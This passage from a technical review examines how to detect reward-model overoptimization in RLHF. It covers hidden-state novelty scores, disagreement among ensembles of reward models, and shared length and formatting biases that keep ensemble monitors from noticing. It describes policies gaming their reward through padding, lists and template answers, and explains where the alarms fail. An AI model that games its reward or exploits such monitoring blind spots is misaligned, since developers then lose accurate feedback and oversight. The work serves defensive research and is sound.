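The paper on the energy score left style for future work, and the score wrongly treats overrated responses as familiar. Two ordinary responses with rewards of 0 have an energy score of −0.69. If padding raises both rewards to 3, the score drops to −3.69, which is supposed to indicate more familiar text. Policy training optimizes for high rewards, so it pushes the score toward apparent familiarity. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt also changes the score without changing any predicted preferences. The energy score is therefore a poor way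 to detect overoptimization, though it may help detect garbled or foreign text that earns low rewards.

### Prediction error as a novelty score

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a method that doesn't require a covariance matrix. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the hidden state that a frozen reward model computes for each response. The predictor sees only typical responses, so its error should be small for similar text and larger for unfamiliar text. The squared error is the novelty score, and best-of-n then selects the response with the highest value of

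reward − λ × novelty.

They trained the predictor on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to grade-school maths questions from GSM8K. They then tested it on other GSM8K questions, on harder problems from MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward only | Novelty only | Both |
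|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Selecting by novelty alone means choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward. This worked best on the two harder tests, which is stronger evidence that the reward model failed there than that novelty is harmful. Even the most typical answers to MATH-500 problems were wrong at least 86% of the time.

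In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong answer to a word problem first out of 1,000, and subtracting the novelty score moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues attribute the answer's novelty mainly to its lack of a final line in the required format. The score might therefore have been just as high for a correct answer without that line, and too low to demote a wrong answer that included it.

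The paper also proves, in a simplified linear model, that the penalty improves on ordinary best-of-n. The proof assumes that the reward model is accurate in familiar directions, which rules out a length bias that already exists within the annotated range. It also assumes that unfamiliar directions contribute nothing to true quality, so novelty can never be an improvement.

Accuracy also depends on the predictor's size and on which network it is trained to match. Larger predictors matched the reward model's hidden states more closely than smaller ones (an error of 0.127, compared with 0.24 to 0.28), but gave lower accuracy at n = 512 (78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82%), probably because they also reproduced the hidden states of unfamiliar text. When the predictor had to match a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. The score therefore depends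 on what the reward model represents, and if its hidden states barely vary with length, the prediction error probably won't either.

As with InfoRM, the typical responses came from the starting policy. Training the predictor on annotated responses instead would bring the score closer to a check of whether an output falls outside the range of the preference data.

### The policy's own hidden states

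Huang and colleagues found that the policy's own hidden states reflect preference. On average, the hidden states of a preferred and a rejected response were less similar than those of two responses with the same label, and the gap widened in deeper layers. Pairs with more similar hidden states also had smaller differences in reward.

Their method feeds these states into the reward model and updates its scoring layers as the policy trains. It raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points, but it adapts the reward model without flagging unfamiliar outputs. It also doesn't extend the annotated range, because the updates add no new judgements and only use pairs made from the responses that the reward model itself scores highest and lowest. If the reward model overrates length, many of those pairs will favour the longer response.

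Similarity between the policy's hidden states is also an awkward measure of novelty. Two padded answers that exploit the same bias may have similar states and similar rewards. Training also changes the policy's weights, so the same text has different hidden states at different checkpoints. A developer can avoid this second problem by passing every response through one frozen model.

Wang and colleagues' survey describes a warning sign measured on the changing policy itself. As a policy begins to exploit its reward model, the total magnitude of its final-layer hidden states drops sharply compared with the reference policy's, apparently because the policy starts to ignore the prompt and fall back on a template. This method is called energy loss, but it is unrelated to the energy score. Ignoring the prompt is closer to a harm than novelty is, but a policy could answer every question faithfully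 at three times the necessary length without showing this drop.

### Closer to the training data, with less agreement

All these detectors assume that a reward model is more reliable near its training data. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report a case that seems to contradict this. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO at three values of β, the coefficient that keeps the policy near its reference. They then trained each version on GSM8K questions, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. They used one reward model's hidden states to measure the cosine distance between each version's responses and the average UltraFeedback example.

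As β rose from 0.31 to 2.38, the cosine distance fell from about 0.175 to 0.163, so the responses were closer to the reward models' training data. The standard deviation of the three reward models' scores, a common measure of uncertainty, rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09.

Three settings of one model family can't support a general rule. Sahoo and colleagues report perfect rank correlations and call the one between β and reward exploitation statistically significant. But three values in random order are in increasing order one time in six, so no ranking of three settings can reach the usual 5% level. The change in cosine distance corresponds to an angle shrinking from about 34 degrees to 33, and the paper doesn't report how much this varies between training runs. The paper describes measuring distance before the further training and uncertainty during it, so the two figures may not come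 from the same outputs.

The proposed explanation is also weak. The paper attributes the result to the policy's outputs becoming less varied at high β, but their entropy, which measures variety, was nearly the same in all three versions (0.81 to 0.82). Its conclusion also describes the responses as pushed away from the training data, which contradicts its own measurements.

In one example from the study, a smaller cosine distance didn't bring more agreement between reward models. This is unsurprising given the two-feature example, where the shorter of the two responses, which was repetitive, was closer to the average in a straight line but had a much larger Mahalanobis distance. Like straight-line distance, cosine distance to a single average ignores how the training data vary. The study gives a reason not to be reassured by a small cosine distance, but it is too small to show that staying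 near the reference policy generally makes reward models less reliable.

### Testing whether a detector registers length

A developer can measure how much information about length a representation contains. The test fits a linear regression that predicts length from the hidden states of half the annotated responses, then calculates R², the share of variance explained, on the other half. For Mahalanobis distance, R² also gives the expected effect of a change in length. If the outputs' average length shifts by k standard deviations, and hidden states vary with length as they do in the annotated data, the shift adds about

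k² × R²

to the average d². A 3 SD shift adds 9 when R² = 1 but only 2.25 when R² = 0.25. With 128 numbers and 256 outputs, chance typically moves the average by about 1, so the smaller increase would be easy to miss.

For other detectors, the developer can apply the padding test to annotated responses and see whether their novelty scores rise. The developer can test style the same way, for example by adding headings or turning paragraphs into lists to see whether formatting affects the scores.

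A detector may also measure little besides length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple length statistics often matched or beat more complex methods at detecting false statements by language models, because wrong answers tended to be longer. A hidden-state detector should therefore be compared with a plain token count. If it can't separate policy outputs from annotated responses of the same length, it adds nothing to the token count.

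## Using disagreement among reward models as an alarm

When a policy's outputs fall outside the length and style range of the preference data, reward models trained on that data may extrapolate differently, which makes their scores for the same response diverge.

Measuring this spread, or disagreement, requires neither gold labels nor a list of features to watch. It can reveal only errors that differ between members of the ensemble.

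### Computing disagreement

1. Train about five reward models on the preference data, with different random seeds or, better, starting from different pretrained models.
2. Choose a few hundred held-out prompts and a fixed set of baseline responses for each, either annotated responses or samples from the reference policy.
3. At each checkpoint, sample several responses per prompt and score them with every member.
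4. From each score, subtract that member's average score for the prompt's baseline responses, then divide by a fixed scale for that member.
5. Record the standard deviation (SD) of the members' adjusted scores for each response, and the rank correlation between members across responses to the same prompt.

The adjusted score of member j for response y to prompt x is

g_j(x, y) = [r_j(x, y) − b_j(x)] / τ_j,

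where b_j(x) is the member's average score for the baseline responses and τ_j is its scale.

The subtraction is necessary because only differences between rewards affect the predicted preferences, so each member's scores can include an arbitrary constant, or offset, that varies from prompt to prompt. In the following made-up example, three reward models score a baseline response and a policy's response to each of two prompts:

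| | Model A | Model B | Model C | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, baseline | 4.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| Prompt 1, policy | 5.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Prompt 1, difference | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Prompt 2, baseline | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Prompt 2, policy | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 2, difference | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.6 |

All three models predict that the policy's response to prompt 1 would beat the baseline 73% of the time, although their raw scores for the policy's responses differ far more on prompt 1 than on prompt 2. They disagree on prompt 2, where one model prefers the policy's response, one is indifferent and one prefers the baseline.

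Offsets can also hide a real increase in disagreement. If offsets contribute 3 to the variance of the members' scores and real differences contribute 1, tripling the real differences' contribution raises the total variance only from 4 to 6.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, remove most of the offset during training. They add a small penalty to the loss for each pair of responses,

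0.01 × [r(preferred) + r(rejected)]².

For rewards of 5 and 4, the penalty is 0.81. Subtracting 4.5 from both reduces the penalty to zero without changing the predicted preference. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, adds the same kind of penalty to its ensembles' training loss. The penalty applies only to training prompts, so rewards on other prompts will be centred only as far as the effect generalises. Subtracting baseline scores after training works for any prompt, and for public reward models that the developer can't retrain.

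The baseline responses have to stay the same throughout. Suppose a policy doubles the length of every answer, which raises one member's scores by 2 and lowers another's by 1. Subtracting each member's average over the new answers would remove this disagreement.

Real reward models disagree even after the offsets cancel. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) show that ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), the median variance across ten reward models exceeded 3.81 in every dataset, a standard deviation of about 2. That variance is in raw scores, but the paper also examined score differences between preferred and rejected responses, where offsets cancel, and attributes the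 spread to genuine disagreement.

### Scale and rank correlation

Subtracting a baseline doesn't put the scores on a common scale. Suppose two members rank every response identically, but one gives rewards 20% larger. When the first scores a response 1 above the baseline, the second scores it 1.2 above. Once training raises the first score to 5, the second is 6. The gap has grown fivefold, although their rankings are still identical.

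Dividing by τ_j reduces this problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set each model's scale on calibration data that they don't use for training, selection or the final evaluation. They also prove that a global calibration can leave prompt-specific offsets in the spread, so a developer needs both adjustments. The scale must stay the same across checkpoints, because rescaling each checkpoint's scores to an SD of 1 would hide a general rise in disagreement.

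Rank correlation avoids both problems, since neither an offset nor a change of scale affects the order of responses to a prompt. With five responses and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 20.

Swapping two neighbours in the order gives 0.9, and reversing the whole order gives −1.

But range restriction affects rank correlation too, which falls when a policy's responses become more alike. Suppose each member's score is the sum of a part that all members share, with variance V across responses to a prompt, and independent noise with variance 0.25. Reducing V from 1 to 0.25 lowers the ordinary correlation between two members from 0.8 to 0.5, and the rank correlation behaves similarly. The spread doesn't change in this case, so plotting both statistics helps to identify the cause:

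| Spread | Rank correlation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | Rewards are rising and the members' scales differ |
| Steady | Falls | The policy's responses have become more alike |
| Rises | Falls | The members are extrapolating differently |
| Steady | Steady | No new disagreement, but the members may share an error |

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment is still the most informative test of how reward models diverge. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The copies differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of text they trained on. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, with different seeds, for each of three tasks: Reddit post summaries (TL;DR), helpful dialogue, and factually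 consistent news summaries. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out data, so a developer looking only at test accuracy would have considered them interchangeable. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy on TL;DR with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.8 percentage points, and no SD exceeded 1.2 points for any task or size.

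However, the reward models often chose different summaries when selecting the best of 64. Two of the largest models chose the same summary 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% of the time if they did not. Random choices would match less than 2% of the time.

The published averages also show how much of one reward model's score gain appears in the other models' scores. On TL;DR, picking the best of 64 summaries raised the selecting model's score by 2.21 on average. The scores from models with other pretraining seeds rose by 1.68, or 76% as much. With only two summaries to choose from, the gains were 0.64 and 0.49, about the same share. The gap between the gains therefore grew from 0.15 to 0.53 even though the share barely changed. Stronger selection on an imperfect score always widens this gap, so a wider gap alone isn't evidence that outputs have left the annotated range,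 and the share is a better statistic to track.

Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and computed the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation fell during training, particularly with a weak KL penalty, and was substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds. Some of the fall could come from the summaries becoming more alike, but best-of-n choices, which all came from the same starting policy, also differed more between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

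More varied ensembles also selected better responses. The table shows how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy, using the average score of five 3-billion-parameter models:

| Reward used for selection | TL;DR, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

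The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. PaLM 2, a Google model that wasn't trained on those preferences, also judged ensembles better than single models. But its judgments showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-n selection for dialogue.

Ensembles reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning but didn't remove it. When the researchers cut the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 with the smallest reward models on TL;DR, the judge's average score fell by 1.39 with a single reward model, by 0.92 with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds, and by 0.45 with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds. All members of an ensemble also rewarded some of the same drifts in length and style, which neither averaging their scores nor using their disagreement could correct.

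### Choosing members that differ

Changing the fine-tuning seed is the least compute-intensive way to vary the members, but they still have the same pretrained knowledge and generalise in much the same way. In some ensembles, the members also share most of their weights. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles with several small output layers on one shared network, and others with low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights), which an earlier comparison found more effective against reward exploitation. If the shared network is frozen and barely represents some feature, small output layers have little information about that feature that could make their scores differ.

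Pretraining several models is too expensive for most developers, but they can fine-tune public models from different families on the same preferences. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that responses designed to fool one leading reward model rarely fooled another. The researchers searched for responses that one model scored high and a second scored low, which partly explains the result for that second model.

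Reward models from different model families may still share errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 policy on the average judgement of four language models: the policy itself, a Llama, a SmolLM and a Mistral. The policy's accuracy on grade-school maths first improved, then declined while the ensemble's reward kept rising. Averaging failed here, but the result doesn't show whether disagreement would have given a warning, because a large rise in one model's score can raise the average.

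*RewardUQ* found that a reward model's size and starting weights affected accuracy and calibration more than other design choices. It recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. This makes sense for predicting ordinary preferences, but starting every ensemble member from the same tuned model could make their errors more alike. An alarm might work better with slightly less accurate members that have less in common.

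### The case for ensembles and the early doubts

The strongest early results in favour of ensembles come from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, and in some experiments flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators. They then trained five small reward models on identical data with different seeds and combined their scores in three ways:

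- the mean
- the lowest score, known as worst-case optimization
- the mean minus λ times the variance, known as uncertainty-weighted optimization.

For best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, all three methods improved the final gold reward over the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the reward scale has its zero, so they aren't comparable with win rates. The mean still overoptimized with noisy labels, but the two conservative methods did not. With PPO, those two methods needed a KL coefficient of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Four or five ensemble members gave most of the benefit.

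The most relevant result for an alarm is that the variance among ensemble members rose when PPO trained the policy on their mean score, almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. Disagreement can therefore grow substantially during training even if the members differ only in their fine-tuning seeds.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had found that disagreement predicted error only weakly. They trained an oracle reward model on human comparisons of summaries, used it to label data, and trained ensembles on some of those labels. For each pair of summaries, they compared the members' disagreement about the probability of a win with the ensemble's error relative to the oracle. (Adding a constant to all of a member's rewards doesn't change these probabilities.) The highest rank correlation was 0.36, with 42 members; with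 three members it was 0.25. Asking humans to label the pairs with the most disagreement improved the reward model no faster than asking them to label random pairs.

With a correlation of 0.36, disagreement is a poor test of individual responses. If disagreement and error were both normally distributed, flagging the 10% of pairs with the most disagreement would catch only about a quarter of the 10% with the largest errors. An alarm for a whole checkpoint can work with a weaker correlation because it can average over hundreds of responses, but disagreement must still rise when errors do.

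These results conflict less than they seem to. Gleave and Irving asked whether disagreement identifies individual mistakes on existing summaries. Coste and colleagues asked whether combining scores improves the outcome of optimization, which it can do even if disagreement predicts individual errors poorly. Both teams fine-tuned all members of an ensemble from a single pretrained model, so the kind of diversity doesn't explain why their results differ. Gleave and Irving suspected that this made their ensemble members too similar, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results with different pretraining seeds support that explanation.

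The source of the labels helps explain why Eisenstein and colleagues were more pessimistic than Coste and colleagues. Human annotators may consistently favour length or copying, and every reward model in an ensemble can learn that preference, whereas random label flips contain no such pattern. In a synthetic experiment like that of Coste and colleagues, the gold model both supplies the labels and measures success, so if the gold model overrates long answers, proxies that learn the same bias count as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for TL;DR and dialogue, and examined how the outputs changed as well as how they scored.

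### Lowering the reward or warning a person

A developer can use disagreement to change the reward during training, or leave the reward alone and ask a person to inspect the outputs when disagreement rises. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the first approach, as does a method from Banerjee and colleagues that applies a stronger KL penalty to responses with higher reward variance. In a toy problem with three possible responses, their method lowered the chance of ending up with a policy worse than the starting one from 39% to 0.15%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and average zero, so it doesn't cover a preference for length that the reward models share. In their language model experiments, the method made results more consistent across 80 training runs.

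*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that changing the reward is useful only if the variance reflects gaps in the reward models' knowledge. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with two reward models trained with different seeds. On ordinary responses from the starting policy, the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05, so a penalty there would mostly add noise. On responses from a policy trained to exploit one of the models, the correlation was −0.70. They conclude that disagreement is informative when it is high but not when it is low, which favours an alarm over a constant penalty.

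That conclusion may overstate how well disagreement works as an alarm. Training rewarded the adversarial policy for responses that the second model scored very low, so the second model's scores alone may explain part of the −0.70. The responses were also extreme, including repeated prompts, text without punctuation and gibberish inserted into long answers. When Bukharin and colleagues simply trained a policy for three times the optimal number of steps, its responses were often still good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. Gradual drift in length or style looks more like those quirks than like the adversarial responses.

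Evidence that penalties improve on a plain average is also mixed. Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five judges to choose among 32 answers to each maths question. On 120 test questions, the plain mean chose 12 correct answers, and the uncertainty penalty and the worst-case score each chose 13. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

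As with hidden-state distances, penalizing disagreement weakens it as an alarm. In Coste and colleagues' noisy-label experiment, the variance rose by only about 20% when the reward included a penalty for it. The policy may have avoided unreliable responses, or it may have found responses that all five reward models overrated. A developer who wants both a penalty and a warning should keep some reward models out of the training reward. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier version of this arrangement, in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data in 2022. One supplied the training reward and the other evaluated the results, and their scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point.

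Monitoring also takes less compute than a penalty, which requires every ensemble member to score every training response. An alarm needs only a few thousand scores per checkpoint. The saved compute could be used to run larger monitors or reward models from several families.

### Lead time and false alarms

No published study appears to measure how early disagreement among reward models gives a warning, or how often that warning is false. Sahoo and colleagues came close by recording the disagreement among three reward models and true accuracy on maths questions. But they describe the correlation between disagreement and the gap between proxy and true reward only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest" in their three settings, which isn't enough to choose an alarm level. Coste and colleagues plotted rising variance and falling gold reward in separate charts, but didn't test whether one came before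 the other.

Measuring lead time requires a definition of when the problem begins. *SimHack* (2026), a study of predicting reward exploitation before training starts, uses the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the reward. A developer would probably want a lower threshold, such as 10%, to leave time to intervene. *SimHack* also found that the learning rate, the number of sampled responses and the order of training tasks could greatly change how exploitation developed from the same starting policy. A lead time measured with one training recipe may therefore not apply to another.

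*EvalStop* (2026) reports error rates of the kind that are missing for alarms based on disagreement. Its detector, which uses outside evaluations of the policy, was correct in 98.3% of its alarms and stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. A detector that waited for the training loss to level off stopped 24.7% of healthy runs and caught 38.3% of bad ones, because the loss levelled off at about the same point in both.

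A synthetic setup like Coste and colleagues' could produce comparable figures for disagreement, because the gold reward is available at every step. It would need many training runs, some that overoptimize and some that don't, with the alarm level fixed before anyone looks at the gold reward. It should also include policies that improve by writing in ways the preference data don't cover. Reward models may also disagree about those responses, and a test without them would underestimate the false alarms.

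## Why reward models that agree can share the same bias

Reward models trained on the same preferences can all overrate the same feature. As a policy exaggerates that feature, the models' scores rise together, and their disagreement stays low or grows too slowly to matter. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that a response deserves its reward.

### Five drifts that every member rewarded

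Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes in their policies' outputs that an ensemble had failed to prevent. They trained one policy on the average score of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, the more varied of their two kinds of ensemble, and others on single members. Tracking simple statistics of the outputs during training, they found five large shifts:

| Task | Feature | In the preference data | After training on the ensemble |
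|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Answers formatted as lists | About 8% | About 50% |
| Reddit summaries | Length | Slightly greater in preferred summaries | Doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Text shared with the post | Slightly greater in preferred summaries | Doubled |
| Factual news summaries | Length | No preference data | Fell rapidly |
| Factual news summaries | Numerals | No preference data | Fell rapidly |

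Policies trained on single ensemble members drifted in the same directions. Three of the five members brought the share of lists to about 50% on their own, so averaging the members could cancel little of the drift.

The increase in copying in Reddit summaries may simply reflect their increase in length. Eisenstein and colleagues measured copying as the number of characters in the longest sequence that a summary shares, in order, with the post, and that number tends to grow with the length of the summary. Since both doubled, the proportion of copied text may hardly have changed.

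The news summaries are a different kind of failure. Their reward models were trained on labels for whether one text follows from another, and a short summary without numbers contains fewer claims that could contradict the article. The models may have correctly scored such summaries as consistent with their sources. If so, the problem was what the reward measured, and using more accurate or more varied models wouldn't have fixed it.

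Eisenstein and colleagues picked these five shifts by hand, so the list shows that shared errors occur but not how common they are. Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well where two responses are close in quality, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. (Detectors based on distance in hidden states don't depend on the members extrapolating differently.)

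### Common labels

If annotators favour longer answers, every reward model trained on their labels can learn to do the same. Models trained on the same labels are also exposed to the same chance patterns. Suppose annotators are indifferent to length, but the longer response happens to win in 53% of a sample of 1,000 pairs, about two standard deviations above an even split. That chance pattern is in the training data of every model trained on the sample. Training each model on a separate sample would make the chance patterns differ, but a real 55% preference for longer responses would show up in all the samples.

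Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, two based on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on the Skywork preference data. They rewrote responses to strengthen one feature at a time and asked people to compare the versions. On the pairs that tested jargon and those that tested vagueness, the models contradicted the human majority more than half the time on average, so on at least some pairs three or more of the four were wrong together. For lists, the models contradicted people only about 15% of the time. When the models agreed that a list was better, they were therefore often right on these pairs, though this is weak evidence about a policy that puts half its answers in lists.

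The preference labels probably don't explain all of the shared bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three proprietary language models from different companies as judges. The models chose the more sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue data, lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, at roughly 8%, so annotators had no visible overall preference for lists. They could have preferred lists on some kinds of prompt and disliked them on others, so that the two preferences cancelled out. Otherwise, the reward models learned to favour lists from something that tends to accompany them, or acquired the tendency in pretraining.

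### Common pretraining

Reward models start from pretrained language models and keep some of their leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every word in the model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one based on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those based on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower.

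The researchers then trained two reward models of their own, one from each family, with identical data and settings. The gap between them narrowed during roughly the first third of training on 77,000 preferences and then stopped closing. In further runs, reducing the gap substantially took about 100,000 preferences or more.

This is evidence that reward models from the same family share a bias. It also supports mixing families in an ensemble, since a Llama and a Gemma reward model would disagree about "Freedom". But reward models based on Qwen leaned toward relationships even more than those based on Gemma, so an ensemble of the two would share that bias even though the base models come from different companies. The experiments used one-word answers and did not test for length or formatting bias.

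The five T5 models that Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained with different seeds vary much less than models from different families do. All five had the same architecture and drew their training text from the same collection, so they could all learn the same associations about which features go with good writing.

### Easy examples

Reward models also learn length easily. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes through the data and recorded, for each training pair, the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. They averaged this gap over the last four passes, grouped the pairs into bins by average gap, and calculated how often the longer response was preferred in each bin.

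The reward model's few confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed response length. Several reward models trained on such data could easily learn the same shortcut, even with different random seeds.

Training a reward model on only the roughly half of the pairs with low confidence, which removed the easy examples, lowered the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT only from 0.72 to 0.67. Adding different easy examples worked better. Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which the preferred response was written for the prompt and the other was written for a different prompt, so a model could rank them by relevance. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets, and accuracy didn't drop. PPO with this reward model still lengthened WebGPT answers from 100 tokens to 139, compared with 230 under standard PPO.

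Balancing the data by length eliminated the positive correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, it lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62, and accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1%. RLCD's preferences are synthetic. Its developers prompted a language model for good and bad responses, for example by asking for unhelpful ones. Perhaps the reward model learned to recognise detail, which accompanies length in a policy's answers even when the preferred and rejected responses in the training data are equally long on average. The members of an ensemble can therefore share a length bias even if their training data is balanced by length.

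### A shared slope survives the usual penalties

Suppose each ensemble member's reward rises linearly with length, with slopes that average 0.010 per token and have an SD of 0.001 across members. An answer with 200 extra tokens and no extra quality then scores 2.0 higher on average, with an SD of 0.2 across members. Subtracting one SD from the mean still leaves a bonus of 1.8. Disagreement has risen, which is necessary for a disagreement-based alarm, but the policy still gets more reward for writing more.

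For L extra tokens, the mean minus k SDs is

L × (0.010 − 0.001k),

so the bonus for length disappears only at k = 10. At any smaller k, the penalty makes the slope less steep without changing its direction. Taking the lowest of five scores wouldn't help much either. The lowest of five draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.16 SD below the mean, which leaves a slope of about 0.0088.

A penalty on the variance eventually stops the growth, because variance rises with the square of length. The penalised reward is 0.010L − λ × 0.000001L², which peaks at L = 0.010 / (0.000002λ). The peak is at 5,000 extra tokens with λ = 1, and at 500 even with λ = 10.

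The rise in disagreement would also be hard to see, because members differ about many things besides length. If those differences already give a spread of 0.6, the extra 200 tokens raise it only to √(0.6² + 0.2²), or about 0.63.

The correlation between members can even rise as a length bias they share comes to dominate their scores. Suppose the members share only the length slope of 0.010 per token, and everything else in their scores is independent noise with variance 0.25. If the lengths of answers to the same prompt have an SD of 20 tokens, the shared part has variance (0.010 × 20)² = 0.04, and two members' scores correlate at 0.04/0.29, or 0.14. If training widens the SD to 100 tokens, the shared variance grows to 1 and the correlation to 0.80.

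### How correlated errors leave disagreement low

Afrin and Shihab work out in general how much of an ensemble's error appears as disagreement. They write member j's calibrated score for a response as

r_j = q + b_j + e_j,

where q is the response's true quality, b_j is a constant for that member and prompt, and e_j is the part of the error that varies between responses. Over the responses under consideration, each e_j averages zero. Assume for simplicity that every member's error has variance σ² and that the errors of two members have an average correlation of ρ.

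With J members, the variance of the average error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

Var(mean error) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² × [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J.

Now define disagreement as the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, with the constants b_j removed. True quality is the same for every member, so it cancels, and only the errors contribute. For any set of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the average squared distance from it. Applied to the errors and averaged over responses, this gives

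σ² = Var(mean error) + expected disagreement,

and therefore

expected disagreement = σ² × (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J.

The two quantities always add up to one member's error variance. The higher the correlation, the more of that variance survives averaging and the less of it shows up as disagreement. For five members, in units of σ²:

| Error correlation | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective ensemble size |
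|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

The last column is J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ], the number of independent members whose average would have the same error variance. It can't exceed 1/ρ however many members the developer adds. At a correlation of 0.6, the limit is 1.67.

Someone monitoring a training run can miss growing reward model error because ρ and σ² can change together. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 at the start, and training then pushes outputs to lengths where the correlation is 0.9 and each member's error variance is four times as large. Expected disagreement is still 0.32 (4 × 0.08), but the error variance of the mean has risen from 0.68 to 3.68.

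The error variance in these formulas includes a length bias only if the responses vary in length. If every response has the same padding, the padding adds the same amount to every score and becomes part of the constant b_j. One way to include both short and long responses is to pool the baseline responses with the policy's.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how much a search can exploit the error that remains after averaging. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and the mean's error has variance v, then the highest of K scores overstates that response's quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from the constant offsets. For K = 32 and σ = 1, the bound is 2.63 for a single reward model, 2.17 for five members with correlation 0.6, and 1.18 for five independent members. Correlation therefore removes most of the reduction that five independent members would provide.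 These are upper limits, so the actual overstatement may be much smaller.

### Why scores alone can't identify a shared error

A developer might hope that a cleverer statistic than the spread would expose a shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can without further information. Take any function h of the response that averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

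q + h + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j.

Every score stays the same, and so does anything calculated from the scores, including disagreement, rank correlations and the distribution of rewards. Only the unobserved split between quality and shared error changes.

For example, five reward models might all score a long answer 2 points above a short one. The long answer may be better by 2, in which case the models are all correct. But the answers could also be equally good, with every model overrating the long one by 2 relative to the short one, so that h is 1 for the long answer and −1 for the short one. Adding 95 more reward models that give the same scores would not help determine which explanation is correct.

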